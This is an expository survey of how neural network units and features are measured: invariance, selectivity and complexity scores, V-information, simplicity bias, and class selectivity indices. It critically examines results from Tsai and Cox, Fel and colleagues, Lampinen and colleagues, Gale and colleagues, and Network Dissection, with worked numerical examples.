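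The threshold also shows that this kind of selectivity is separate from a unit's preferred stimulus, which stayed the same. Field and Vilanker make this distinction for neurons in the brain's first visual area in *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*. They call the steepness of the drop around the optimal stimulus "hyper-selectivity", and note that a neuron can be narrowly tuned to a stimulus that contains a broad range of frequencies. A selectivity score of zero therefore means that a unit's response falls no faster than a weighted sum's would, not that the unit responds to everything. Later indices usually compare labelled groups instead, like the class and colour indices in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017).

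Capacity has a related problem. All images at 18 degrees tie for the highest response from a weighted sum, so 20 searches would end at 20 more or less arbitrary images. Arbitrary directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the unit would score close to the maximum for the capacity of its invariance but zero for invariance itself.

### One layer compared with two

Tsai and Cox applied the measures to 100 shallow networks with one convolutional layer and 100 deep networks with two. They drew the filter weights at random and never trained them. They varied the filter and pooling sizes (3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels) and the style of pooling. Each network had 32 units of interest at the top, for a total of 3,200 units of each depth.

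The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The only trained part was a linear classifier, which took the networks' outputs as input and reached accuracies of very roughly 66% to 78%. This was competitive at the time with other neural networks that used no outside data. The 2015 version reports that the deep networks were better both on average and at their best.

The optimal stimuli for shallow units were mostly simple striped patches. The invariant stimuli shifted the stripes, and the selective stimuli added what looked like noise. For deep units, the optimal stimuli combined several textures, and both the invariant and selective stimuli deformed shapes in more complex ways.

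The researchers compared the scores using the Bhattacharyya distance, the negative natural log of the overlap between two distributions. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The 2015 version instead gives d′, the difference between the means in units of standard deviation.

| Measure | Bhattacharyya distance | Overlap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.63 |
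| Invariance | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Selectivity | 6.42 | 0.002 | 4.73 |
| Capacity | 1.27 | 0.28 | 3.67 |

Shallow and deep units were thus almost equally invariant, while their selectivity scores hardly overlapped. Tsai and Cox concluded that selectivity, not invariance, is the most significant difference between shallow and deep representations. They argued that selectivity helps recognition because it makes small visual differences produce larger changes in response.

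Selectivity's lead over capacity depends on the index. Its Bhattacharyya distance is five times capacity's, but its d′ is only about 1.3 times as large. The Bhattacharyya distance also grows when two distributions differ in width, and the shallow units' selectivity scores were all close to zero, so their distribution was narrow. For two normal distributions of equal width, a d′ of 4.73 corresponds to a Bhattacharyya distance of only about 2.8.

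There is also a mathematical reason why the shallow units scored zero. Suppose a unit applies several filters without added constants, passes each result through ReLU, and takes the average or the maximum. Doubling the image doubles the unit's response, and the response is a convex function of the image, so its graph never falls below its tangent planes. The tangent plane at the optimal stimulus is a weighted sum of the pixels, with a relative response of cos δ. The unit's response therefore can't fall faster than the cosine, whatever its filters are. A normalization step before the filters could make this argument fail, but the selectivity curve that Tsai and Cox measured lay on the cosine, as the argument predicts. They had also rotated the optimal stimuli by hand, and the responses again fell no faster than the cosine.

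A second layer removes the restriction because its filters can give negative weights to first-layer units, so a pattern that activates those units lowers the response. The difference in selectivity is therefore real, but it follows from the design of the networks and would have appeared with almost any filters, so it gives little information about what training adds.

The other differences are harder to attribute to depth. The shallow units received patches of 11 by 11 pixels and the deep units patches of 21 by 21, so a search on a deep unit had 441 dimensions instead of 121. More dimensions allow more complex optimal stimuli and more varied invariant ones. Shallow networks with larger filters would have separated the effect of depth from that of patch size, at least for complexity and capacity.

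Every difference in the table was significant at p < 0.001, including the small one in invariance. With thousands of units, even a tiny difference will be significant. Tsai and Cox also shuffled individual units between the two groups. This treats the 32 units in a network as independent, although they share a design and, in the deep networks, a first layer.

### Which measures went with accuracy

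The second comparison covered only the 100 deep networks and related whole-layer scores to accuracy, using 16 reference photographs. It added a measure, explanation power, which is the average inner product between the optimal stimuli and the face images that most resemble them, with negative values set to zero. The figures below are rank correlations, which compare how the networks rank on a measure with how they rank on accuracy.

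| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invertibility | 0.64 |
| Explanation power | 0.60 |
| Alignment of selective stimuli | −0.56 |
| Alignment of invariant stimuli | −0.44 |
| Capacity | −0.39 |
| Invariance | −0.31 |
| Selectivity | −0.24 |
| All seven combined | 0.84 |

The negative figures for alignment support the measure, since a lower score means better alignment. Networks tended to be more accurate when the changes they tolerated, and the changes they were sensitive to, resembled differences between faces. The result for capacity fits the example of the weighted sum. Tsai and Cox found that the invariant stimuli of inaccurate networks were mostly noise, and noise in many directions gives a high nuclear norm.

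The figure for selectivity is easy to misread. The area formulas need a linear baseline, which a whole layer lacks, so the 2015 version scores a layer's invariance as the average over δ of

exp(−‖f(x⁺) − f(x̃)‖),

and its selectivity by the same formula with x⁻ in place of x⁺. In a highly selective layer, x⁻ gives a representation far from the reference, which makes this number small. The squares of the 2016 correlations match the values in the 2015 version, so both papers seem to use this formula. If so, −0.24 means that the more selective networks were slightly more accurate, which is the opposite of what the label suggests.

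The formula also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all of a layer's activations lowers both scores without adding or removing information. Networks with larger outputs would look less invariant and more selective, so differences in scale could account for part of both correlations.

Neither correlation is strong. When Tsai and Cox used the accuracies themselves instead of their ranks, the figures for invariance and selectivity were both 0.02. They call these figures Pearson correlations, but the whole list resembles the squares of the rank correlations, so 0.02 is probably the share of variance explained. They suggest that the deep networks were all so invariant and selective that little variation was left to relate to accuracy.

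Tsai and Cox squared the combined correlation of 0.84 and reported that their measures explained 71% of the variance in performance. Because 0.84 is a rank correlation, its square describes variance in the networks' ranks, not in their accuracy. This matters little here, since the corresponding figure for accuracy in the 2015 version is 0.69.

Tsai and Cox also fitted the weights for combining the measures to the same 100 networks on which they reported the result. Seven measures of pure noise would explain about 7% of the variance in such a fit, and the standard correction lowers 0.69 to about 0.67, so the fit itself inflates the result only modestly. A prediction for new networks or another task would be a much better test, and Tsai and Cox say it is unclear whether the measures generalize to deeper networks or very different tasks.

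Most of the predictive power came from measures that use face images. The complexity, invariance, selectivity and capacity of single units, averaged over each network, explained 34% of the variance in accuracy. Adding these four averages to the seven measures for whole layers raised the total only from 71% to 73%.

Invertibility was the best single predictor, and its correlation stayed similar when Tsai and Cox replaced structural similarity with other ways of comparing images. They took this as evidence that deep networks implicitly work as generative models, which can produce images as well as classify them. But their networks had random filters and had not learned to model anything. A simpler explanation is that the networks differed in how much detail they preserved. A network with few first-layer filters or wide pooling loses detail, which could make faces harder to reconstruct and to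 tell apart. The correlation doesn't show that making a network more invertible would make it more accurate.

### From random to trained networks

No one appears to have published a repeat of the whole set of measures on trained networks. The closest experiments cover parts of the set, and they suggest that some results would change.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They searched for six natural-looking images that together maximized a unit's total response plus a bonus that grew with the smallest distance between any two images. They raised the bonus as far as they could while keeping the average response above 90% of its maximum. In one early layer, this made the images between two and 100 times as far apart as without the bonus.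 All 256 units in that layer were more invariant than units in a copy of the network with random weights.

This result makes it risky to generalize from Tsai and Cox's random networks, in which invariance differed little between shallow and deep units. The effect of training also varied between networks. In ResNet-50, another network trained on the same images, Cadena and colleagues found far fewer units that ignored a texture's position.

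The work of Cadena and colleagues also points to a weakness in the capacity score, which relies on random starting points to produce varied stimuli. They tested a model of a brain cell that responds at more than 80% of its maximum to suitable stripes in any position. Without the bonus for distance, four of six searches ended at the same image, because one position was slightly better than the rest. The 20 searches behind a capacity score could converge in the same way and miss most of the variation a unit tolerates.

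The method in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) is closer to the invariance and selectivity curves. Tsai and Cox fixed the distance from the optimal stimulus and looked for the highest and lowest responses, whereas Wang and Ponce fixed the response and looked for the nearest and farthest images that produce it. A large ratio between these two distances means that the response falls steeply in some directions and slowly in others.

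Wang and Ponce used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and tested 60 units in each of six layers. The ratio was large in the middle layers but averaged only 1.77 in the layer before the output, where the response fell at a similar rate in every direction. Tsai and Cox's random networks showed the opposite trend, with a wider gap between the curves in the second layer than in the first. The two results don't strictly conflict, since Wang and Ponce measured perceptual distance between images from a generative model, while Tsai and Cox measured angles between arrays of pixels. But they show that two random layers are a poor guide to how tuning changes over the full depth of a trained network.

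Wang and Ponce also searched from random starting points and found images farther from the original peak than any they could reach from the peak itself. They concluded that units usually have several separate peaks, and that the peaks are most isolated in the late layers. Curves that start from a single optimal stimulus describe only the region around one peak.

The hope of using such searches on living neurons has been met more fully. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) found the images that most strongly activated individual visual neurons and mapped the responses around them. These responses formed smooth, bell-shaped peaks. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used neurons' responses to guide the search through two kinds of generated images. Neurons in earlier visual areas responded more strongly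 to images built from textures, while many in a later area responded equally well to textures and objects.

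## Feature complexity: how much computation a feature needs

Tsai and Cox's complexity score describes a unit's optimal stimulus, and it is highest for a unit that copies a single pixel, which takes no computation. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that is closer to computation, based on how early in a network a linear probe can read a feature. A feature is simple if a probe can read it from the first layers, and complex if it becomes readable only near the output.

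### Usable information

The measure is based on V-information, the information about a target that a restricted class of predictors can extract. Fel and colleagues use the example of a photograph encrypted with a standard cipher. Anyone with the key can restore the photograph exactly, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted version has lost no information about what the photograph shows. But a linear probe estimating the amount of grass from the encrypted pixels would do no better than always predicting the average, so the V-information about grass is zero for linear probes.

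Processing an image can never increase its Shannon information about a feature, but it can increase the V-information, as decrypting a message does. A network's layers can therefore make a feature easier to read, and Fel and colleagues measure at which layers this happens.

Let z be the value of a feature, x an input and V a class of predictors. Each predictor outputs a probability distribution η over the possible values of z. Then

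- H_V(z) = the lowest average of −log η(z) that any predictor in V achieves without seeing x
- H_V(z|x) = the lowest average when the predictor sees x
- V-information, I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|x).

Fel and colleagues use linear probes whose output is a bell curve with a fixed variance of 1/2. For these probes, −log η(z) is the squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best guess is the mean of z, and the average squared error is the variance of z. The V-information is therefore

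I_V = Var(z) − (the probe's mean squared error) = Var(z) × R²,

where R² is the share of the variance that the probe explains. If z has a variance of 1 and the probe's mean squared error is 0.2, the V-information is 0.8.

### Scoring 10,000 features

Fel and colleagues applied the measure to a ResNet50 that they trained on ImageNet to an accuracy of 78.9%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract features from the penultimate layer. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which, like a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of directions for rebuilding the activations. They learned ten directions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or 10,000 in all, about five times the number of channels in the layer.
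2. For each feature, fit a linear probe at every layer to predict the feature's value from that layer's activations.
3. Convert each fit into V-information.
4. Average over the n layers and subtract from one:

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(layer ℓ → z).

Here are two invented features in a network with four layers, both with a variance of 1:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
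| Blue sky | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Insect legs | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A high score means a complex feature. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but in the formula, the appendix and the results, 1 means complex and 0 means simple.

Scores from networks of different depths are not directly comparable, because a feature that is perfectly readable in the last of n layers and nowhere else scores 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 with four layers and 0.9 with ten. The score also depends on the feature's variance. A feature with a variance of 0.5 scores 0.5 even if every layer encodes it perfectly. Fel and colleagues expect the variance to be around 1 or somewhat less, but using R² alone would remove this dependence.

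### What simple and complex features look like

The researchers sorted the 10,000 features into 150 groups and examined 30 of them. The simplest groups responded to colours such as those of sky and sea, to lines, to blurred backgrounds and to watermarks. Groups of medium complexity included some that responded to parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex groups responded to structured parts of objects, such as ears, whiskers and insect legs.

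Simple and complex features also took different routes through the network. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, as a transformer block does, so information can pass through unchanged along a skip path. Fel and colleagues studied the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features using centered kernel alignment, which measures the similarity between two sets of activations. For the simple features, the skip path carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards. The complex features formed gradually, with contributions from both the skip path and the new computation in each block.

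Complex features tended to appear later in training. To measure when a feature appears, the researchers fitted probes to the penultimate layer at each of the 90 training epochs and averaged the results over epochs, as they had over layers. The correlation between the two averages was nearly 0.5, so the depth at which a feature becomes readable only moderately predicts when the network learns it.

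Complex features also mattered less to the network's decisions. Each class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's outputs, so a feature contributes its value times a weight. Fel and colleagues defined importance as the average size of this contribution. After the first epoch, importance showed no clear relation to complexity, but by the last epoch the important features were mostly simple. A feature's scale alone could produce this relation, because larger values raise importance and a larger variance lowers K. But the relation was absent after the first epoch, which suggests that scale is not the whole explanation. Although each complex feature contributed little, removing more and more of them noticeably lowered accuracy.

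The average complexity of the top 1% of features by importance fell during training, while the average for all features rose quickly and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. However, they extracted a new set of 10,000 features at each epoch, so the top 1% need not be the same features each time. Simpler features may have replaced complex ones at the top without any single feature becoming simpler.

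### When a linear probe misses a feature

The score measures computation correctly only if each layer makes every feature as linearly readable as it can. Fel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its final layer. If a layer stores a feature in a form that a linear probe can't read, the V-information is too low and the complexity score too high. This could happen to features that share a unit in the middle layers, like the pair that Shi and colleagues analyzed.

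Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is weakest early in training, because the layers have not yet organized their features. Some of the apparent simplification of important features could therefore come from the layers becoming easier to decode with linear probes.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. This proves that a system can compute with information that no simple probe can read. A network that worked this way could use a feature at every layer, but a linear probe would not find it until the final decryption. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and nobody expects an image classifier to learn it.

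### Other definitions of complexity

Researchers have also defined complexity in ways that do not involve probes at successive layers. The definitions apply to different things:

| Definition | What receives the score | What makes the score high |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | A feature | Linear probes can read it only in late layers |
| Redundancy | A layer | Few units duplicate one another |
| Intrinsic dimension | A layer | Representations vary in many independent ways |
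| Token diversity | A sparse autoencoder's feature | Many different tokens activate it |
| Description length | A rule for predicting labels | A network needs many examples to learn it |
| Parity length | An artificial task | The task involves many bits |

**Redundancy.** Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, call two units equivalent if exchanging them leaves the network's computation unchanged. A layer's complexity is its number of units, counting each group of equivalent units once. If three of a layer's five units are interchangeable and the other two are unique, its complexity is 3. Trained units are never exactly interchangeable, so Chen and colleagues merge units whose incoming and outgoing weights are close, and the measured complexity depends on how close the weights must be. They found that complexity rose and then fell with depth. Among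 networks with the same structure, those with higher complexity performed better.

This definition measures variety more than computation. A layer with 100 edge detectors, each for a different angle, would score 100, although each is easy to compute. Fel and colleagues nevertheless found that features with high V-information complexity tended to be less redundant, which they describe as confirming a link with Chen and colleagues' measure. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the redundancy of single features by masking 10%, 50% or 90% of the units and checking how much of the feature's similarity to the layer remained.

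**Intrinsic dimension.** A curled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to specify a position on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension use the number of neighbours near a point. When the radius doubles, that number grows about fourfold on a sheet and eightfold in a solid. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer in six language models from 10,000 short passages of text, and treated it as a measure of feature complexity.

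The intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers, where earlier studies had found that language models build abstract features. Layers with a higher dimension were also better at predicting the brain activity of people listening to stories. The rank correlation in language models was 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrodes, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 in speech models. These results suggest that the dimension reflects something meaningful in language models, though not necessarily the amount of computation. Random noise, for example, has a very high intrinsic dimension but no meaningful features.

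**Token diversity.** Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a small transformer that predicts events in medical records. Its tokens stand for events such as a test result or a prescription. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer and counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature. From the input to layer 6, the average rose from 2.9 to 29.9, and the share of features that responded to a single token fell from 45.7% to 0.5%. One layer-6 feature responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and to a high white blood cell count.

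A feature can respond to many tokens without being complex, since a polysemantic feature that activates on 30 unrelated events would get the same score as one that represents a sophisticated medical concept. Most layer-6 features were less mixed than that. For 92.2% of them, more than half of the activations came from one category of event, although categories such as "medication" are broad. A complex feature can also respond to only one token, such as one that activates on a drug only when an earlier test was abnormal. Only 21% of the features reappeared when the researchers trained the autoencoder from a different random start, so the averages are more informative than any single feature.

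**Description length.** Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. To transmit the labels of N examples, a sender could describe a prediction rule and then correct its errors. Apart from a constant that is the same for every rule, the expected cost in bits is

L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule's description and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. L is the measure of complexity. The researchers estimate it by training networks on more and more examples and adding up the extra prediction error before the networks have mastered the rule. A simple rule, on this definition, is one that a network learns from few examples.

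**Parity length.** In a parity task, the label depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd or even. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses about half the bits in each task and treats a longer string as a harder feature. This gives precise control over difficulty, since adding bits makes the task harder without changing how well the feature predicts the label.

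### Whether the definitions agree

Paren expects most definitions of simplicity to be highly correlated in practice, because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) instead says that the notions of simplicity in the literature are not equivalent. No one appears to have computed all the measures above on one network, so the evidence is piecemeal.

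Some of it supports Paren. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) used the parity of four bits as a hard feature and a single input bit as an easy one. The parity required a deeper and wider network, more training steps and more examples.

Definitions of complexity can disagree about the same feature. The parity of ten known bits out of 20 is simple by the length of the shortest program, which only has to add the ten bits and check whether the sum is odd. But it is extremely complex by the number of examples a network needs to learn it, because no smaller group of those bits carries any information about the answer. Measures for whole layers can also differ from V-information. Redundancy-based complexity and intrinsic dimension both fall towards the output, while the most complex features by V-information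 are those that become readable only there. These results are compatible because a late layer can hold a small variety of features that each took a lot of computation.

The definitions are therefore not interchangeable, and anyone claiming that one network has learned more complex features than another needs to specify the measure. V-information comes closest to measuring the computation behind a single feature, provided that the network's features remain linearly readable.

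### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to rely on simple features even when complex ones would help, which is called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always beside cars and ones always beside trucks. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph made no difference. The 2026 paper used spectral analysis to identify the most important features and found that networks generally do learn from the photographs. The two findings may be compatible, since a network can encode a photograph without using it to predict the label.

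A network's reliance on a feature can depend on more than the feature's complexity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). For example, a large object can be more available than a small one even if both are equally complex. The paper showed that networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units inevitably rely too much on available features, while linear networks do not. A network could even rely more on an available feature than on a more predictive one.

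The distinction is harder to keep in measurements. In experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a misleading feature rose as its correlation with the true label rose. The availability score also did not detect a second misleading feature that the network learned later than the first.

Work since 2025 has made the bias look less like a fixed preference and more like something that depends on the data, the architecture and the task. Marty and colleagues' formula predicts that the amount of data matters. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and costs 0.1. With 1,000 examples, colour is cheaper, at 600 bits against 1,200. With 5,000 examples, shape is cheaper, at 1,600 bits against 2,600. The switch comes at

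N = (1,100 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,500 examples.

Experiments tested this on images of digits that also had informative colours and watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks switched from simpler to more complex features at close to the predicted sizes (correlation 0.976). This close agreement partly reflects the method, because the predictions came from networks trained on each feature separately. More data was not always better, because with enough examples the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermark, which predicted the training labels better but would be useless on images from elsewhere.

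Architecture also affects which features a network learns easily. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) attributes some failures of transformers to a bias towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips. A parity's output changes whenever any one of its relevant bits flips. In Paren's experiments, transformers coped better than multilayer perceptrons with noisy labels but worse with long parities. Both networks reliably learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples, the perceptron reached 22 bits, but the transformer did worse than before because it learned more slowly from varied data and ran out of training steps. With more steps, it reached 20 bits from 240,000 examples. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

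Researchers studying image models often equate simple features with low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness across the image. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures often learned from a few low-frequency components, even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the labels better.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) built a measure on the same idea for CLIP models, which match images to captions. An older method blends one image gradually into another and adds up the changes in the model's score. A large total may mean that the function is complex or only that its output is large. The new measure blends only the low or only the high frequencies and divides the low-frequency total by the high-frequency total, which removes the effect of scale.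 When they smoothed the activation function of a model based on ResNet-50, which should strengthen the simplicity bias, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. The pattern was less regular in a larger ResNet, and the ratio measures only the kind of simplicity that low frequencies capture.

The best amount of bias depended on the task. After further training, models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike their training data, while models with a weaker bias were better at resisting changes designed to mislead them.

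### How complexity distorts the analysis of representations

Most of these experiments let simple and complex features compete to predict one label. Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by training networks to output both. One network received 32 bits and had two outputs, one for a single bit and the other for the parity of four other bits. It learned both perfectly. But Lampinen and colleagues report in the later article that the single bit explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the parity only about 5%.

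These percentages come from a regression that predicts the representation from the feature, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the representation. In a layer with two units, for example, the first might be 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance and the hard feature 10%, even though a probe can decode both perfectly.

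Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can determine that exactly one of two bits is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 but not both, or by checking the two possible cases separately. These methods produce different intermediate values, which spread the variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from all patterns of its input bits, the gap disappeared.

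The network used the hard feature in producing its answers. Moving the representation along the hard feature's direction changed the network's answers about that feature without affecting those about the easy one. The shift needed was smaller than for the easy feature, as expected from the hard feature's smaller variance.

Many common analyses give more weight to directions with high variance, so they can miss such a feature. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, is the clearest case. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but identified the hard one only at chance, and it needed at least four components to do better. Comparisons between networks were also misleading, because two networks that both computed parities could look less similar to each other than to a network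 that computed only easy features.

Sparse autoencoders carry the same risk, because a feature with little variance contributes little to the reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues extracted their 10,000 features by minimizing this error, so their dictionary may have left out some complex features that the network uses.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In images of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, as expected, but ResNets favoured shape, even though it was the slowest feature to learn. Perceptrons trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. Frequency also matters, since features present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

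Cosine distance gave similar results, so changing the measure of similarity is not an easy remedy. Ignoring variance would give noise the same weight as real features. Ablation can confirm that a network uses a direction, but only after someone has found it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the network does and checking whether the known features account for all of it. This would be easy in their experiments, because a network that answers questions about parity must encode parity somewhere. It is much harder for a system whose abilities nobody has fully listed.

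## Selectivity: how narrowly a unit responds

A selective unit need not be complex. For example, a unit that responds only to a particular shade of green requires very little computation. Tsai and Cox measured selectivity by how steeply a unit's response falls around its optimal stimulus. Most other researchers compare its responses to labelled groups of inputs, such as photographs of cups and photographs of bowls.

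### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index of this kind from neuroscience. They compute a unit's average activation for each class of test images, and then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. For a feature map, they first average over positions. A score of 0 means that the unit's average is the same for every class, and 1 means that it is active for only one class.

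Here are three invented units, tested on ten classes of equal size:

- Unit A averages 0.9 for cups and 0.1 for every other class. Its score is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.80.
- Unit B averages 0.9 for both cups and bowls, and 0.1 for the other eight classes. The average outside the top class is (0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 ≈ 0.19, so its score is 0.71 / 1.09 ≈ 0.65.
- Unit C has an activation of 1 on a tenth of the cup images and 0 on everything else. Its averages are 0.1 and 0, so its score is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.

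Unit C gets the highest possible score even though it responds to only one cup image in ten. It would still score 1 if it responded to a single cup image, because the index compares average responses and does not depend on how many images produced them.

The index can also undervalue a unit that carries a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalization, a common way of rescaling activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information. Neither measure shows whether a network relies on a unit. Testing that requires an intervention such as ablation.

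The formula assumes that activations are never negative, which was true of the ReLU networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. Many transformers use functions that can give slightly negative values, and averages of 0.2 and −0.1 would produce a score of 3. Adding a constant also changes the score. If all of unit A's activations rose by 1, its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.27, although it would separate cups from other objects just as well as before. For a dead unit the formula gives 0/0, and Morcos and colleagues set the score to 0, so a unit that can look perfectly invariant is counted as unselective.

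### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the index with measures that treat a unit as a detector for a class. These measures set a threshold and count the images above it:

- precision = the share of images above the threshold that belong to the class
- recall = the share of the class's images that are above the threshold
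- specificity = the share of all other images that are below the threshold
- informedness = recall + specificity − 1.

Average precision is one way to avoid choosing a threshold. It ranks all the images by activation, computes the precision at the position of each cup image, and averages the results.

The table below gives these measures for the three units, with cups as the class and 1,000 images in each class. Units A and B are each assumed to respond equally to all images within a class. Recall and informedness are calculated at the threshold that maximizes informedness.

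| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Precision among the top 60 images | 1.00 | about 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Informedness | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Unit C's average precision is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first term comes from the 100 cups it detects, at a precision of 1. The second comes from the 900 it misses, which tie with all the images of other classes, at a precision of 0.1. Ranking the images at random would score about 0.10. The mutual information is between a unit's response and whether the image shows a cup, and it cannot exceed 0.47 bits.

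Precision alone doesn't reveal the problem with unit C, because every image it responds to shows a cup. This matters because Bolei Zhou and other researchers used precision among a unit's top 60 images to identify "object detectors" in 2015. They required a precision above 0.75, and one unit in AlexNet passed because 50 of its 60 images showed lamps.

Informedness gives unit C a low score but unit B a high one, because bowls are only one of the nine other classes. This problem grows with the number of classes. Among 1,000 classes, a unit that fired on every cup and on 1% of everything else would have an informedness of 0.99, but would produce about ten false positives for every cup. Precision and recall together are therefore more informative than any of these single measures.

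Gale and colleagues applied the measures to about 5,200 units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. The class selectivity index and precision both overestimated selectivity. The units that looked most selective missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. None came close to being a "grandmother cell", a unit that responds more strongly to every member of one class than to anything else. Researchers had found such units in recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once.

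All these scores depend on the inputs tested. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes a neuron in a human patient that responded selectively to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 other images would also have activated the neuron. The 2018 paper avoided this problem by using a task small enough to test every possible input.

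### Overlap with labelled regions

A class label applies to a whole photograph, but a unit may respond to only part of it. Network Dissection, a method described by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compares a unit's feature map with labelled regions. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. The method has four steps:

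1. Collect a unit's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked and the labelled regions by the number in either. This ratio, added up over all the images, is the intersection over union (IoU).
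4. If the highest IoU exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

Missed regions enlarge the denominator, which lowers the score of a unit like C, but may not lower it enough for the unit to fail. The marked region always covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so if cups cover 5%, even a unit that responds only to cups can score at most about 0.5/5 = 0.10. That unit would still pass easily, despite missing nine tenths of the cup area.

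Zhou and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to showing that a particular unit detects an object. Gale and colleagues again found many misses and false alarms when they examined units that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors in two other networks. Some of the disagreement could come from the labels. A photograph labelled "desk" may contain a lamp, and in a count based on whole-image labels, a lamp detector's correct response would be recorded as a false alarm.

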